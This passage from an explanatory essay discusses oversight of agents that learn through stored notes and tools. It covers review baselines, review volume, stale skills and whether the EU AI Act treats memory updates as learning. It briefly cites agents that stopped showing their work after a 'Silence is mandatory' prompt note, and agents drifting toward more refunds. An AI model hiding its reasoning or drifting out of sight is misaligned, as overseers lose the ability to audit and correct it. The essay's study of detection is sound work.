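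A reviewer also has to choose what to compare each change with. Suppose the reviewer rejects any edit that adds more than five refunds per 100 conversations, and each proposed edit adds two. If the reviewer compares each version with the previous one, 20 edits can pass and together add 40 refunds per 100 conversations. If the reviewer compares each version with the first approved version, the third edit fails. The second method takes no extra work per test, but the operator has to keep the original and decide openly when to replace it.

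### Readable state and the volume of review

Lin and colleagues make the strongest case for keeping learned changes outside the weights. They argue that weight updates are opaque to auditors, and that fixing one problem by training can damage unrelated abilities. People can read a stored tool or rule, test it, trace it to the failure that prompted it, and remove it without touching anything else. Lin and colleagues favor external state over training but don't rule training out, and A-Evolve's general design also allows weight updates.

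On this view, frozen weights are useful even if they don't prevent drift, because most of the drift then happens in a form that people can inspect. The token market partly supports this. Anyone who had read "Silence is mandatory" in a prompt could have guessed why the agents had stopped showing their work, but the same habit would have been much harder to find in the weights.

People are unlikely to read every note that a large group of agents writes. If 1,000 agents each write five notes a day and each note takes one minute to review, reviewing them takes 83 hours a day, or more than ten full-time reviewers. Automated tests can do much of this work, but people then have to maintain the tests. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes a project in which a simulated robot acquired skills over 123 rounds. People made 113 repairs to the project's tests, memory and other supporting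 code, about twice the number of skill changes it accepted.

Approved entries can also go out of date. The same work discusses a system that checks each entry only once, when it enters the library, and whose developers acknowledge that entries may later become stale or misleading. It also cites a test in which agents had to update skills after a software release. The best of the six agents scored 69.7 per cent.

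A reviewer can't predict what a collection will do just by reading each item. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026) cites a case in which expanding sets of helpful skills to 202 lowered the pass rate by 21 percentage points. This result isn't typical, but a reviewer who approved each skill separately could have missed the drop. Agents may also not use the information they have. In *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), the retrieved memories included the correct value in 55 test episodes, but the agent acted on it in only 30 of them.

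A large volume of notes makes readable state less useful for preventing problems but has less effect on how well people can find and undo them. Someone who notices that refunds have doubled can search the notes for "refund", remove the suspicious lines, and run the agent again. This works only if the operator has kept the history and measures the agent's conduct often enough to notice the change.

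### Whether the EU AI Act covers memory updates

The European Union's AI Act defines an AI system partly as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" (wording from artificialintelligenceact.eu). It sets further requirements for high-risk systems that "continue to learn" in use. A shop's refund agent probably isn't high-risk, but an agent that ranks job applicants is. If learning meant only training, a provider could avoid these further requirements by freezing the weights and letting the agent rewrite its notes.

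The European Commission's *Recital 128* describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out" and doesn't mention weights or training. Read plainly, it counts memory updates as learning if they change how the system does its job. For example, an agent fits the description if it stores a lesson from one applicant and ranks the next one differently because of it. A provider could argue that a note is only data and leaves the algorithm unchanged, but the recital also covers changes to a system's performance. That argument is even weaker for agents that rewrite their own tools or code. Recitals only guide interpretation, however, so this isn't settled law.

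If these updates count, the provider has to plan for them. A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, the official check against the Act's requirements, after a substantial modification. Article 43(4), in the copy at myctrl.tools, exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment. A provider could specify, for example, that an agent may remember the format of applicants' files but not its opinions of applicants. If the agent then learned to prefer graduates of one university, the exemption wouldn't cover that change. The change would be a substantial modification if it could affect the system's compliance or alter its intended purpose.

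Article 15(4), also on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires developers of systems that continue to learn to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. A stored note can create such a loop by producing the evidence that confirms it. According to the European Commission's *Recital 155*, monitoring after release is key to dealing with the risks of systems that continue to learn. Such monitoring could catch drift that no test before release could have found.

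CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a research center on regulation, shows how much remains unclear. In one example, which it treats as borderline, a company uses a hiring system's settings to adjust its scoring weights and cut-off. This may change the system's risks even though its code and training data stay the same. In June 2026, the Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification. The high-risk rules will apply only from late 2027 or 2028. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) tracks the amendments that a regulation of July 2026 made to the Act.

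General-purpose assistants are a harder case because, as CERRE notes, they usually have no initial conformity assessment, so there is no approved baseline to compare a later version with. An assistant with agentic features may also take on high-risk work by itself, even if nobody deployed it for that purpose.
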